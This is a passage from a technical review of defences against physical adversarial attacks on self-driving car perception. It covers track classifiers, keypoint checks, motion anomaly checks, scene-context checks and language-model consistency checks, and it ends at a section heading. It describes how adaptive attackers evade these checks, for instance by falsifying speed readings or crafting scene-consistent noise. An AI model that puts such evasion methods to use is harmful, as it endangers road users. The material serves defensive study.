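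When a self-driving car follows a truck at a steady distance, an attacker can change the shape of the truck's bounding box so that, judged by the box alone, the truck could be a person in front of a stopped car.

Man and colleagues give an example from BDD100K in which one vehicle follows another at 30 mph (13 metres per second). A simulated patch designed without considering the defence made the detector label the front car a person but left the box wide, so the check raised an alarm. The adaptive patch also made the box tall and narrow, and the track classifier accepted the box as a person's.

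The ego vehicle's speed resolves the ambiguity by simple addition:

object's speed along the road = ego speed + rate of change of distance

| Scene | Ego speed | Rate of change of distance | Object's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at a crossing, person standing ahead | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Following a truck on a highway | 20 m/s | 0 | 20 m/s |
| Approaching a person who is walking away | 20 m/s | −18.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |

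Nobody runs at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), so the label "person" in the second scene is almost certainly wrong. The exception is someone riding something, such as a motorcycle. A detector may label the rider a person, and an alarm based on speed would then be false.

When the box is constant, the calculation doesn't even need the distance. The pinhole formula gives

rate of change of distance = −distance × growth rate of the box

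If the box isn't growing, the closing speed is zero whether the truck is 10 metres ahead or 60. The distance also matters little when the box grows slowly. If it grows by 5% per second, the gap is closing at 1.5 metres per second for a truck 30 metres ahead and at 3 metres per second for one 60 metres ahead. With the car travelling at 20 metres per second, the truck's speed is then 18.5 or 17 metres per second, and both are far too fast for a pedestrian.

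An attacker could try to fake the missing growth. The car would close at 18.5 metres per second on a person walking 30 metres ahead, so the person's box would at first grow at 62% per second, and the car would reach the person in 1.6 seconds. To match this, the false box would have to grow to fill the image in that time while the truck stayed 30 metres away, and a pattern confined to the truck can't make it do that.

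### Ten numbers per frame

PercepGuard does not apply this addition as a fixed rule. It appends the measurements to each box and leaves the network to learn how they fit together. Each velocity has three components, so the input grows from four numbers per frame to ten:

(x, y, h, w) + (three for ego velocity) + (three for relative velocity)

The LSTM grows only from 11,000 to 12,200 parameters. The ego velocity can come from the car's speed sensors, and the relative velocity from LiDAR or radar. Man and colleagues also suggest using live weather, speed limits and road layout from maps, and the car's pitch, roll and yaw, but they tested only the two velocities.

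They trained this version on 1,000 videos from the Carla simulator, each 200 seconds long, because the simulator records the exact velocity of every object. To imitate real sensors, they added random errors to the velocities with a standard deviation of 1, on a scale from 0 to 60 mph.

Accuracy on unattacked tracks stayed at about 92%, because in ordinary traffic a person's box already has a person's shape and the speed mostly confirms what the box shows. The speed becomes useful when an attacker has falsified the box's shape.

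### When the attacker controls more than the camera

Man and colleagues then attacked the ten-input version with adaptive patches of 60 × 60 pixels. At first, the attacker could alter only the camera's images. In later tests, the attacker could also falsify the LiDAR's relative velocity, the speed sensor's reading, or both, in perfect synchrony with the patch.

| What the attacker controls | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
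|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 88.76% | 99.35% | 0.6% |
| Camera and LiDAR | 89.90% | 97.88% | 1.9% |
| Camera and speed sensor | 90.47% | 85.26% | 13.33% |
| Camera, speed sensor and LiDAR | 90.85% | 72.74% | 24.76% |

Falsifying the LiDAR reading barely helped the attacker, while falsifying the speed reading raised the success rate more than twentyfold. The network can already estimate relative speed from the growth of the box, so the LiDAR reading is mostly redundant. But the network cannot tell from the box how fast the ego vehicle is moving, so an attacker who can report a speed of zero can make the highway truck look like a person at a crossing again.

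The paper presents the 99.35% as an improvement on the 86% that the boxes-only check achieved against patches of the same size. As with the larger-area tests, the two figures come from different datasets. The boxes-only check was not tested in the simulator, so some of the 13-point gain could come from easier data.

The table is better evidence, because all four rows use the same network and the same kind of data. Detection fell by 14 points when the speed reading was false, so an accurate reading matters. This figure may overstate the benefit of adding speed, since a false reading probably helps an attacker more than a missing one.

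The last row supports that suspicion. With both velocities under the attacker's control, the check did worse than the boxes-only version did on BDD100K. Man and colleagues explain that a larger network is easier to attack. It may also help the attacker to set six of the ten inputs directly, rather than having to change them through a camera and a detector. An extra sensor therefore strengthens the check only if it is harder to falsify than the camera.

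The attacker seems unable to tamper with the speed sensor. The known attack on wheel-speed sensors requires equipment within a few centimetres of the victim's car, so the driver of the truck ahead couldn't carry it out from his own vehicle. Someone with access to the car's internal network could easily change the reading, but the threat model excludes such an attacker.

### The road tests

In their road tests, Man and colleagues used either the monitor on the pickup truck or a small projector taped to the following car's dashboard. A dashcam recorded the scene and stamped each frame with the speed from its GPS receiver. The researchers copied these speeds by hand and gave them to a network trained in the simulator. The network received the car's forward speed but not its relative velocity or any information about turning.

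The researchers drove in a parking garage by day and night, but on a campus street only at night, because daylight was too bright for both devices. They first filmed the truck from 1 to 10 metres behind, without the monitor, and then searched for patches that changed the predicted class from "truck" to "person". Before displaying a patch, they doubled its red and green and halved its blue to correct for the equipment's colour errors.

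| Shown on the truck | Device | Accepted by the detector | Flagged by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pictures of people | Monitor | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Pictures of people | Projector | 58.8% | 100% |
| Pictures of stop signs | Monitor | 40.0% | 100% |
| Pictures of stop signs | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |
| Pattern, attacker unaware of the check | Monitor | 52.2% | 100% |
| Pattern, attacker unaware of the check | Projector | 27.3% | 100% |
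| Pattern, adaptive attacker | Monitor | 45.5% | 100% |
| Pattern, adaptive attacker | Projector | 20.0% | 100% |

The projector did worse partly because its image wobbled and the driver could not refocus it as the distance changed. The stop signs may have done badly because the pictures left out the pole, which the detector may use as a clue.

The paper reports 45 videos and 43 detections in 45 attacks, which does not quite match its table. Many attempts failed the three-frame test for an effective attack, and the smallest whole numbers that produce the table's percentages are 96 attempts and 46 successful attacks. Some videos must therefore have contained more than one attempt, and the figure of 45 attacks may be an error. The detection rate is about 96% either way.

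Even the confidence interval of about 85% to 99% is optimistic, because it treats the attacks as independent. They all used the same pickup truck and the same few routes, so they could not have revealed a weakness that appears only with another vehicle or road.

The total also mixes misclassifications of the truck with detections of objects that weren't there, which the ordinary pictures caused. By the smallest counts, 25 of the 46 attacks used ordinary pictures and 21 used computed patterns. Only six of those 21 came from an adaptive attacker. The check caught all six, but that result is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 54%.

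The pictures of people are nevertheless a useful test of whether the car's speed reading helps. A picture of a person gives a box with a person's proportions, so its shape should look normal to the track classifier. The check still flagged most of these pictures and missed only two, both at about 2 mph, as one would expect if it relied heavily on speed. Man and colleagues did not report how a network without the speed reading would have done on the same videos, which would have shown whether it did.

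For some other labels, the blind spot covers a wider range of speeds. A cyclist can ride at 20 mph, so speed would not expose a truck labelled "bicycle" in city traffic. Speed would not expose a truck labelled "stop sign" either while it waits at a light.

### A label that changes on an unchanged object

PercepGuard has to learn how people and cars usually move. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a defence that works without learning this. Because a car does not turn into a person, if the label changes while the object in the box visibly remains the same, something has probably interfered with the label.

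To judge whether the object is the same, PhyScout uses keypoints, which are small distinctive spots such as corners. A pixel qualifies if at least 12 neighbouring pixels in a row, on a small circle around it, differ clearly from it in brightness. From the keypoints in successive frames, the software works out their positions in three dimensions. It then predicts from the recent motion where each one should appear in the next frame, finds the best match there, and averages the distances between prediction and match. For misclassification, the rule is

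alarm if the label changes and the average error stays below a threshold

If a different object had really appeared in the box, its keypoints would match the predictions badly and the error would be large. A small error means that the same object is still there with a different class label.

Xu and colleagues tested the rule by running Baidu's Apollo software in the Carla simulator with a stopped car ahead. From the 50th frame on, they changed the detector's label from "car" to "bird". The self-driving car does not treat birds as obstacles, so it would have driven into the other car. The error stayed far below the threshold of 10, which satisfied the rule.

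For this attack, the check took 56.5 milliseconds on a desktop computer's main processor, without using the graphics processor that perception software usually occupies. Finding the keypoints took over 90% of that time. Apollo takes about 208 milliseconds to turn a wrong perception result into a control command, so a warning could arrive early enough to stop the command. The check used about 8% of the main processor during driving.

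But this test changed only the label. On the highway, the screen that changes the label also covers the old keypoints on the truck's tailgate and creates new ones when it lights up. The error could then rise above the threshold just as the label changes, so the rule would not raise an alarm. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that physical attacks may alter the keypoints and that their measures need further validation outside the simulator. Their threat model also excludes conspicuous, large-scale alterations, and a screen on a tailgate is arguably one.

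The rule also misses the attack if the screen is already on when the truck comes into view, because the first label is "person" and it never changes. A track classifier could still detect the mismatch, because it compares the label with the object's motion rather than with an earlier label. Detectors also sometimes switch between "car" and "truck" when no attacker is present, and the published rule would count that as an attack unless engineers grouped the two classes.

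Xu and colleagues also considered attackers who know the method. In one test they moved keypoints by 15 pixels in a recorded frame of a car waiting at a traffic light, choosing dense clusters first. They had to move more than 62% of the matched keypoints before the error affected the car's estimated position. In another, they computed patches of 32, 64 and 96 pixels square to raise the error as far as possible. The average error reached 3.47, 3.40 and 4.69. (The last figure cannot be right, since the paper gives 4.51 as the maximum for that size.)

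These results suggest that a small patch has little effect on the keypoints of a whole frame. In the truck case, however, the rule uses only the keypoints inside one box, and most of those could lie on the screen itself. An attacker would need to disturb only that group, and neither test measured how hard this is.

The physical test did not cover misread classes either. It used a disappearance attack, in which printed stop signs were altered to make the detector miss them. A small indoor robot drove towards the signs at 1 metre per second, and PhyScout detected every altered sign without a false alarm. The paper gives the number of trials as 20 in one passage and 10 in another.

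### Erratic driving as evidence

A defence can also examine the car's motion instead of the object. *VisionGuard* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that physical attacks work in some frames and fail in others. A car whose detector repeatedly loses and finds a stop sign will brake, release the brake and brake again, so its motion will be less regular than when it stops for a real sign.

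VisionGuard measures the car's position, heading and speed with GPS and an inertial measurement unit, which senses acceleration and rotation. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements with a physical prediction, turns the readings into one estimate. A simple statistical model then forecasts the car's motion from its recent history. One forecast uses a longer stretch of that history, and another uses a shorter stretch but predicts further ahead.

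If the car departs from both forecasts by more than set limits, VisionGuard enters a warning state, typically for 50 time steps. The warning is not yet an alarm, because a car also departs from its forecast when it starts braking for a red light. During the warning, VisionGuard adds up the departures:

accumulated error = sum of (gap from short-term forecast + gap from long-term forecast)

It raises an alarm if the sum passes a third limit. In one simulated run with an ordinary stop sign, the warning began at frame 25 and lapsed because the braking was smooth. With an altered sign, the warning began at frame 35 and became an alarm at frame 65.

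Han and colleagues ran each attack ten times in a simulator, and VisionGuard detected all of them. Most of the attacks targeted stop signs, and several of these made the detector or classifier misread the sign. VisionGuard also detected every attack in nine sets of conditions, including rain, fog and twilight. In further tests of the warning period, with 20 ordinary and 20 attacked runs per setting, it detected 95% or 100% of the attacks. The longest warning periods caused false alarms in 5% to 10% of ordinary runs because harmless irregularities had more time to add up.

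Outdoors, a small ground vehicle approached stop signs at 5 metres per second from 10 metres away. VisionGuard caught the altered signs in all 30 runs. It raised no false alarms for ordinary signs on the left, but its false alarm rate for those on the right was 3.3%, which would be one run in 30. The vehicle had no GPS receiver, so a detailed map supplied its position.

The method takes only 3.1 milliseconds per frame. In the same comparison, PercepGuard takes 32 milliseconds, just fast enough to keep up with a camera at 30 frames per second. That figure probably includes the object detector, since the track classifier itself needs very little computation.

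The comparison of detection rates is less informative. PercepGuard detected 0% of runs in which an attack hid the stop sign, as expected of a check that needs a box, and 100% of runs in which an attack disguised it as a speed-limit sign. The second result is surprising because the two signs produce nearly the same boxes. Han and colleagues counted a run as detected if even one frame or short period triggered an alarm, and their comparison includes no false alarm rate for PercepGuard. A check that often raised alarms about ordinary signs would have had the same score.

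VisionGuard's main drawback is that it can detect an attack only after the car starts to move abnormally. At the simulator's ten frames per second, the alarm came between half a second and three seconds after the first warning. A car at 30 metres per second travels 90 metres in three seconds. If an attack makes the car stop suddenly on a highway, the alarm could easily come after the braking it was supposed to prevent.

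It also depends on the attack failing in some frames. Han and colleagues argue that this is unavoidable, and offer a proof that the chance of fooling every frame shrinks exponentially as the number of frames grows. The proof treats the frames as independent, so an attack that succeeds in 95% of frames, for instance, would have less than a 3% chance of succeeding in 70 consecutive frames. But successive frames are nearly identical, and a pattern that works in one will usually work in the next, so the proof makes a lasting attack look much harder than it is.

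Han and colleagues' review of videos from earlier attacks is more persuasive, since the attacks flickered as a car approached a fixed sign. The screen on the truck ahead may well be steadier, since its distance and angle barely change. They restrict their threat model to stationary attack objects, exclude screens and projectors, and trust GPS and the inertial sensor.

The VisionGuard paper does not include an attack designed to keep the car's motion smooth. To address an attacker who knows the settings, it varies the alarm limits and finds that similar values suit different attacks and conditions. It acknowledges that an attack steady enough to stay below the first limits would never trigger a warning. Even a steady attack that did trigger one might escape the alarm. If the detector reported "person" in every frame, the car would brake once and smoothly, as it would for a real pedestrian,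 and VisionGuard has no other evidence to tell the two apart.

*VisionGuard* (2024) comes with public code and saved sensor data, but it could not include the process for collecting new data because its simulator, LGSVL, was no longer maintained. Other researchers will therefore find the simulator results hard to extend.

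## Checking an object against the rest of the scene

Some false labels fit both an object's track and the car's speed, as when the software labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. The surroundings might expose the error, because a stop sign usually stands at a junction, near a stop line or a crossing, where a speed-limit sign would be out of place. Checking the scene also takes only one frame, so the software doesn't have to track the object first.

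### A profile for each region and a network for each class

*Connecting the Dots* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) presents SCEME, a defence built on this idea. SCEME uses the regions that Faster R-CNN proposes before classifying them, and several of these regions usually overlap on the same object.

For each region, SCEME starts with r, the list of numbers that Faster R-CNN uses to classify it. SCEME then links the region to all the others and to the image as a whole. The links supply four kinds of context:

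- other regions on the same object, which should get the same class
- other objects, with their positions and sizes
- the background
- the whole scene

Two gated recurrent units, which are simpler relatives of the LSTM, mix this context into r. One handles the other regions and the other handles the whole scene. Each has an update gate and a reset gate, which control how much of the original r survives the mixing. The gate values therefore reflect how the region relates to its surroundings, and SCEME stores them with r as the region's context profile:

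profile = (r, update gate 1, update gate 2, reset gate 1, reset gate 2)

SCEME then tests the profile with an autoencoder, a neural network trained to compress its input into a much shorter list of numbers and rebuild the input from that list. Li and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each class on profiles from unattacked images, so each one rebuilds profiles typical of its class well and others poorly.

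When the detector labels a region, SCEME passes the region's profile to the autoencoder for that label. If a patch makes the detector label a car as a "person", the "person" autoencoder receives a profile with a car's appearance and surroundings, and should reconstruct it poorly. SCEME flags the region if the difference between the profile and its reconstruction exceeds a threshold.

### How much of the result comes from context

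Li and colleagues tested SCEME on PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, two collections of everyday photographs with 20 and 80 object classes. They attacked single objects with faint noise or with stickers added digitally to the images. For comparison, they adapted feature squeezing, an older defence that simplifies an image's colours and smooths it, then checks whether the predicted class changes. The table gives the AUC for detecting misclassification attacks, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

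| Images and attack | Feature squeezing | SCEME with r only | Full SCEME |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, faint noise | 0.724 | 0.866 | 0.938 |
| VOC, stickers | 0.779 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| COCO, faint noise | 0.681 | 0.901 | 0.959 |
| COCO, stickers | 0.699 | 0.972 | 0.989 |

Most of SCEME's advantage remains when the autoencoders receive only r, without the gate values. Li and colleagues point out that r already contains some context, because the deeper layers of the detector draw on most of the image. But r also describes the object's appearance, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of context from that of appearance.

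SCEME could detect attacks even in images with only one object. Against faint noise on COCO, its AUC was 0.976 for images with one object, 0.891 with four and 0.965 with six. When there were no other objects for comparison, SCEME must have detected the attacks from the object's appearance, its background or disagreement between overlapping regions. The number of regions made a clearer difference, with the AUC rising from 0.896 for objects with one to three regions to 0.988 for those with nine to twelve.

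In a separate test on 1,000 misclassified stop signs, SCEME detected 54% at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 74% at 1% and 89% at 5%. Feature squeezing detected none at 0.1% or 1%, and 3% at 5%.

These false alarm rates are per region. A scene with eight objects and six regions on each has 48 regions, so a rate of 0.1% per region could mean a false alarm in as many as 5% of scenes. Li and colleagues also motivate their method with a confusion involving a speed-limit sign, but their COCO evaluation didn't include that class. The other classes were car, dining table, chair, bowl, giraffe, person, zebra, elephant, cow and cat. A giraffe is much easier to recognize as out of place at a junction than a speed-limit sign is.

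### Describing the scene in a sentence

SCEME takes its profiles from inside Faster R-CNN, so it can't work with single-pass detectors such as YOLO and must be retrained whenever the detector changes. *Exploiting Multi-Object Relationships for Detecting Adversarial Attacks in Complex Scenes* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2021) avoids both problems by using only the detector's output. Its check, SCENE-BERT, turns the detected objects into a sentence and uses a language model to score how well the words go together.

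SCENE-BERT divides the image into a three-by-three grid. Each "word" in its sentences combines an object's class with the cell that contains the object's centre, such as "bus, middle cell". With 80 classes and nine cells, the vocabulary has 720 words. Yin and colleagues made sentences from the datasets' correct labels, hid some of the words, and trained the model to predict the hidden words from the rest.

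To check a new image, SCENE-BERT hides each object's word in turn and records the score that the model gives to the hidden word:

scene score = lowest score of any object, given all the others

Suppose an image contains two cars, a traffic light and a bus that an attacker has caused the system to label "dining table". The cars and the traffic light make a dining table very unlikely, so that label scores close to zero. The scene's score is the lowest score of any object in it, and a low enough scene score raises an alarm. Using the lowest score is a drawback on busy streets, because each additional object is another chance for a correct label to score low.

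SCENE-BERT detected misclassification attacks on VOC with an AUC of 0.88 for Faster R-CNN and 0.89 for YOLO. SCEME's AUC on the same Faster R-CNN test was 0.93. On COCO, SCENE-BERT's AUC was 0.84 for Faster R-CNN and 0.86 for YOLO. It did much worse against attacks that hid an object, because a scene with many objects remains plausible when one disappears. Its AUC for those attacks on COCO was 0.55, barely better than guessing. The tests excluded images with only one object, where the model would have nothing to compare that object with.

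Yin and colleagues found two attacks that SCENE-BERT detected and SCEME missed. One changed the label of a bird beside another bird to "boat", and the other changed a horse's label to "dining table". They suspect that SCEME's autoencoders relied too much on appearance in these cases.

### False labels that fit and true labels that don't

SCENE-BERT can't detect an attack whose false label fits the scene. Yin and colleagues give the example of a bus labelled as a car, and argue that such mistakes are less dangerous because they are unlikely to make a self-driving car hit the bus. But a plausible false label can still be dangerous. If an attack caused one of two pedestrians to be labelled as a horse, the scene would appear to contain a person beside a horse, which is common in photographs. The car's planner might then predict very different movements from those it would predict for a pedestrian.

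The truck with the screen is an even harder case. People are among the most common objects in street scenes, so nearby cars and traffic lights do little to make a "person" label suspicious. A highway might make it suspicious if the check had learned that people rarely stand in the lanes. But the tests used VOC and COCO, which are not driving datasets, so they are weak evidence that the check would learn this.

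A context check could also raise a false alarm when an object is correctly labeled but unusual for the scene, such as a horse loose on a highway, which the car still has to avoid. Both teams measured false-alarm rates on photographs from the same collections they had used for training, so those rates may not hold for rare scenes.

An alarm can also point to the wrong object. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a misclassification involving a horse changed the context profile of an unattacked person nearby, and SCEME flagged the person. They report that this was rare, because the person's own appearance and other context usually outweighed the change.

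### Changing the surroundings as well

An attacker who knows about a context check can alter the context too. In *ADC*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2021) computed noise that changed an object's class while giving every region a profile that SCEME's autoencoders could rebuild. The noise changed no pixel by more than 10 steps out of 255. They set SCEME's threshold to flag 10% of unattacked images, which favours the defence because allowing fewer false alarms would let more attacks through.

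| Dataset and attacker | Misclassification rate | Detection rate | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, unaware | 97.0% | 80.1% | 19% |
| VOC, adaptive | 88.6% | 9.5% | 80% |
| COCO, unaware | 93.1% | 88.1% | 11% |
| COCO, adaptive | 86.9% | 16.3% | 73% |
| VOC, adaptive, noise only on the object | 66.7% | 11.3% | 59% |

On the VOC dataset, SCEME detected four in five attacks by someone unaware of it but fewer than one in ten by someone who knew how it worked. Keeping its workings secret would not have helped much. Yin and colleagues also computed the noise on a substitute detector and substitute autoencoders, trained on different images, and 92% of the successful misclassifications still passed SCEME's check.

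In one altered image, the attack made the detector label a car as a television and part of the parking lot as a table, two objects that often appear together. In another, it made the detector label a car as a bicycle and report a person overlapping it. The attack generally succeeded less often in images with more objects, probably because it had to keep more labels consistent.

The last row of the table is the most relevant to a patch or a screen, which can't change the rest of the scene. Confining the noise to the object made it harder to change the class, but the attacks that did change it got past SCEME about as often as attacks without that limit.

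These were still digital changes to single photographs. A screen on a moving truck would have to produce a suitable profile from many distances and angles, which the *ADC* experiments did not test. They also don't show how SCENE-BERT would perform. An attacker could evade it by choosing a label that already fits the scene, such as "person" on most streets.

PercepGuard did much better against adaptive attackers, flagging about 86% of successful misclassifications with the largest patches. The attacks were too different to compare directly, but part of the gap may come from what each defence takes from the image. The detector computes all of the roughly 20,000 numbers in a SCEME profile from pixels that the attacker may have changed. PercepGuard's boxes have four numbers per frame, and a patch on a truck gives the attacker only limited control over them.

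### Single frames against tracks

Man and colleagues compared PercepGuard with SCEME and with NIC, a 2019 defence that looks for unusual activity inside an image classifier. NIC learns which values ordinary images produce in each layer of the network and in each pair of consecutive layers. It then marks a new image as normal or adversarial according to how well the image's values fit those of ordinary images.

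Both defences judge one frame at a time, so Man and colleagues needed a way to combine their results over a sequence. They recorded 1 for each frame that a defence marked as adversarial and 0 for each one it passed, and tried two scores:

share score = number of marked frames / number of frames

run score = length of the longest unbroken run of marked frames

If a defence marks seven of ten frames in the pattern 1101101101, the share score is 70%, but the run score is only 2. A flickering attack or an occasional missed frame lowers the run score much more than the share score, which may be why the share score gave better results for both defences.

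NIC performed worse than PercepGuard in every test, but it was at a disadvantage. It protects image classifiers, so Man and colleagues cropped objects out of the BDD100K videos and trained two classifiers on the crops for NIC to monitor. They attacked about 9,000 objects with patches and 7,000 with ordinary pictures. The patches were computed to fool an object detector, so they may have caused less of the unusual activity that NIC looks for in a separate classifier.

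NIC fails on ordinary pictures because they contain no computed pattern. The classifier processes a photograph of a person on a monitor much as it would a real person, so NIC detects nothing unusual, even though the "person" is on the back of a truck. The same problem probably affects any defence that looks only for traces of a computed attack. PercepGuard, by contrast, flagged most of the people displayed in the road tests.

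The comparison with SCEME was closer. Man and colleagues switched PercepGuard to Faster R-CNN so that both defences could use the same detector, then used faint noise to make it label cars as people. In this test, PercepGuard detected 98% of attacks, with a 5% false alarm rate. With an adjustable threshold, it offered a better balance of detection and false alarms than SCEME, whose results the paper shows only as a curve. SCEME's performance again varied with the number of objects in the scene, while PercepGuard's stayed roughly constant.

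According to the PercepGuard paper, SCEME can't distinguish a pedestrian in front of a waiting car from a vehicle mislabelled as a pedestrian in front of a moving car, because it uses only a single frame. That argument is sound, but the test favoured PercepGuard. The attacker was unaware of either defence, and labelling a car as a person is the error that bounding boxes expose most easily.

### Feeding scene profiles to a track classifier

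Man and colleagues also combined the two approaches. They gave a track classifier the SCEME profile of an object in each of five frames, instead of boxes. They used 10,000 sequences from four classes (bicycle, bus, car and pedestrian) and trained on 80% of them. They left out trucks because SCEME's version of Faster R-CNN had no truck class.

The classifier was right for 97% of unattacked sequences, a false alarm rate of 3%, and detected 98% of 200 attacked ones. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 95% to 99%. The false alarm rate is slightly lower than for boxes, but the task with boxes was to separate five classes, including trucks.

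It is less clear that context produced the improvement. The classifier worked only when r was its sole input, and accuracy fell below 40% when Man and colleagues used any of the gate values, alone or with r. They describe r as the final result after SCEME has mixed in the context. In *Connecting the Dots*, however, the r in the profile is the region's original list of numbers, from before the mixing. If Man and colleagues used that version, the classifier relied mainly on the object's appearance over five frames, plus whatever context the detector had already included.

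The combined version is also much larger. Its LSTM has 1,000 units and takes 4,096 inputs per frame, which gives it about 20 million parameters, compared with 11,000 for the box-based version. It would probably still run quickly, but it gives up the main advantage of boxes, which is that they are hard for an attacker to control. Man and colleagues did not test it against an adaptive attacker, but the *ADC* results give good reason to expect that one could succeed.

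### Asking a language model about the scene

SCENE-BERT learns only which objects appear together, whereas a general-purpose language model has also learned facts such as that traffic signs don't move. Song, Ozmen and colleagues (2024) used this knowledge in HUDSON, a system described in *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks*. HUDSON collects the label, position and speed of each tracked object from the driving software, along with the car's own movement, the lane, the weather and the type of road. It then writes this out as text for several successive frames.

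HUDSON prompts the model to look for three kinds of inconsistency: an object that doesn't suit its location, such as a 100 km/h sign in a school zone; movement that doesn't match an object's label or speed, such as a pedestrian moving at 70 km/h; and an abrupt change in an object's label or position between frames. The model then chooses a driving action, such as slowing down or changing lanes, and explains its choice.

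Song and colleagues ran 3,300 attack cases in the Carla simulator, each with four clean frames followed by three altered ones.

| Model | Attacks detected | Safe decisions under attack | Time per response | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 86.4% | 11.8 s | 354 m |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 63.6% | 73.9% | 3.23 s | 97 m |
| Gemma 1.1 (7B) | 73.6% | 80.0% | 2.39 s | 72 m |

(The paper's introduction at one point gives GPT-4's detection rate as 84.48%, but the case counts support 83.27%.) Without the instructions, GPT-4 called none of the 330 attacked scenes inconsistent and made a safe decision in only 14.5% of them.

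GPT-4 detected all 700 misclassification attacks, including stop signs changed into speed-limit signs, a substitution that bounding boxes can't reveal. But in 449 cases it gave a sudden change as its reason, and a simple rule that compares labels between frames could have detected the same change. The researchers also assume that the car always has several clean frames before an attack. If the false sign were already in place when it came into view, only its location could reveal it, and GPT-4 did worse in general when it had fewer clean frames.

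The misclassification tests covered stop signs read as speed-limit signs or vehicles, and vehicles read as stop signs, but not vehicles read as people. In other attacks, GPT-4 did worse on pedestrians, detecting 72% of invented ones and only 25% of those whose boxes an attacker had moved into the car's path.

Detection did not always lead to a safe decision. GPT-4 flagged an inconsistency in 90% of scenes with an invented stop sign, but avoided an unnecessary stop in only 13%. In one response, it called the sign's sudden appearance unrealistic but still chose to stop, as a cautious driver might.

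On 100 unattacked scenes, GPT-4 raised seven false alarms. In five, it classified the scene as unrealistic because there were no other objects around the car, although an empty road is ordinary. The other two came from a simulator bug that changed a vehicle's identification number. Real trackers also lose objects and give them new numbers, so such false alarms could be more common on the road. GPT-4 also slowed the car unnecessarily in 10 of the 100 scenes.

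These versions are too slow for emergency braking. Even the fastest model took more than two seconds to respond, and by then a car would usually have reacted to the false label. Song and colleagues suggest shortening the input and output to speed up responses. Newer models and hardware may be faster, but they would need testing to see whether they are fast enough. A slow model could still help review recorded alarms or assess signs far ahead.

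Song and colleagues chose text descriptions over images because an attacker can place misleading patterns in an image that a model processes directly, but can change only a few values in a text description. An attacker could still change those values while keeping them plausible, and the evaluation did not test such an attack.

*Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (2025) continues research on models that do take images as input, called vision-language models (VLMs). *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) shows that the concern about patterns was justified. It describes a texture for a vehicle's whole surface that disrupts how a VLM represents the image, and so affects several driving tasks at once.

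## Checking a label with object parts or a second network

A truck labelled "person" still has wheels, a bumper and a roof, but no head or legs. Software that finds such parts could catch the false label in a single frame, even on an empty road with nothing else to compare. In *VOGUES*, Muller, Man and colleagues (2024) built a check based on this idea, mainly to detect tracker hijacking and attacks that make the tracker lose every object, but it can also catch a wrong class.

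### Matching parts to boxes

VOGUES crops the image tightly around each object and passes the crop to a pose model, a neural network that locates an object's key points. A person's key points include the head, neck and joints, while a vehicle has up to 20, such as the wheels and points on the bumper. VOGUES groups the points into one set of parts per object and draws a box around each set.

It does this without using the detector's boxes. Muller and colleagues also chose networks whose weaknesses differ from the detector's, so that a pattern that fools the detector is unlikely to fool the pose model by accident.

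VOGUES then compares the two sets of results class by class. For the truck on the highway, the detector outputs one "person" box, but the pose model finds no person. The counts differ, so VOGUES raises an alarm.

Even when the counts are equal, an attacker may have moved a box away from its object, so VOGUES tries to pair each box with its own set of parts (a bipartite matching). It allows a pair only if their IoU is at least 0.5. In an example from the paper, the first box has an IoU of 0.89 with its parts, but an attacker has moved the second box, and its IoU is only 0.03. The second box can't be paired, so VOGUES raises an alarm.

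The pairing is harder when two people stand close together. Suppose the IoU values are:

| | Parts A | Parts B |
|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Box 2 | 0.55 | 0.21 |

Matching box 1 with A, its best match, would leave box 2 with B, and that pair's score of 0.21 is low enough to cause a false alarm. A matching algorithm avoids this by pairing box 1 with B and box 2 with A, which puts both pairs above 0.5.

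If the matching succeeds, an LSTM compares the parts with those in earlier frames and raises an alarm if they have moved implausibly. This second stage is meant to catch attacks that falsify the parts too, because false poses often have limbs at impossible angles.

VOGUES would probably miss an ordinary photograph of a person on the truck's screen, because the person has a head and legs. Muller and colleagues say that VOGUES can't detect invented objects, which may look real even to people. PercepGuard flagged most such photographs in its road tests, so the two checks would complement each other.

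### Detection, false alarms and speed

Muller and colleagues first tested VOGUES on digitally altered images, using 197 driving videos from BDD100K and 19,562 still images of people from the MPII collection. VOGUES detected 100% of attacks on vehicles and 99.49% of those on pedestrians. These rates were the same for all four kinds of attack because none of them disturbed the pose model. The four results are therefore close to a single measurement of how reliably the pose model finds parts when it is not under attack.

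In road tests, the researchers used a monitor on the back of a vehicle to make the detector label the vehicle a person. VOGUES flagged the attack in 33 of 36 videos (91.67%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 78% to 97%). The misses involved distant vehicles in darkness, which a car following a truck at night could easily encounter.

VOGUES raised false alarms for 1.78% of 1,600 BDD100K samples and 2.98% of 1,442 MPII images. The paper gives an overall rate of 3.29%, which can't be right because a combined rate has to lie between the two. Weighting the two rates by sample count gives about 2.35%.

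These rates are per sample, whereas PercepGuard's 5% is per track. In the attack tests, each BDD100K sample was a video. If that is also true here, and each video lasted the usual 40 seconds, there would be one false alarm in about 37 minutes of driving, compared with a rough estimate of six a minute for PercepGuard. That would be a large improvement, but it is hard to reconcile with the MPII result. The check could go wrong hundreds of times in a video, yet its false alarm rate was higher for single images.

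VOGUES raised false alarms 20.2% of the time on 782 sports images, often because the detector drew one box around a blurred crowd in which the pose model found several people. Muller and colleagues expect fewer such errors in cars, whose cameras typically keep everything in focus, but a dense group of pedestrians at a crossing might still cause some.

VOGUES processed 23 frames per second on a laptop with a modest graphics processor. Cropping took 0.03 seconds and finding the parts took 0.04, while the matching and the LSTM together added about a thousandth of a second. If these steps run one after another for each frame, an alarm comes about 0.07 seconds after the frame, when a car at 30 metres per second has travelled 2 metres. (Reaching 23 frames per second would then require working on more than one frame at a time.)

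### An attacker who falsifies the parts

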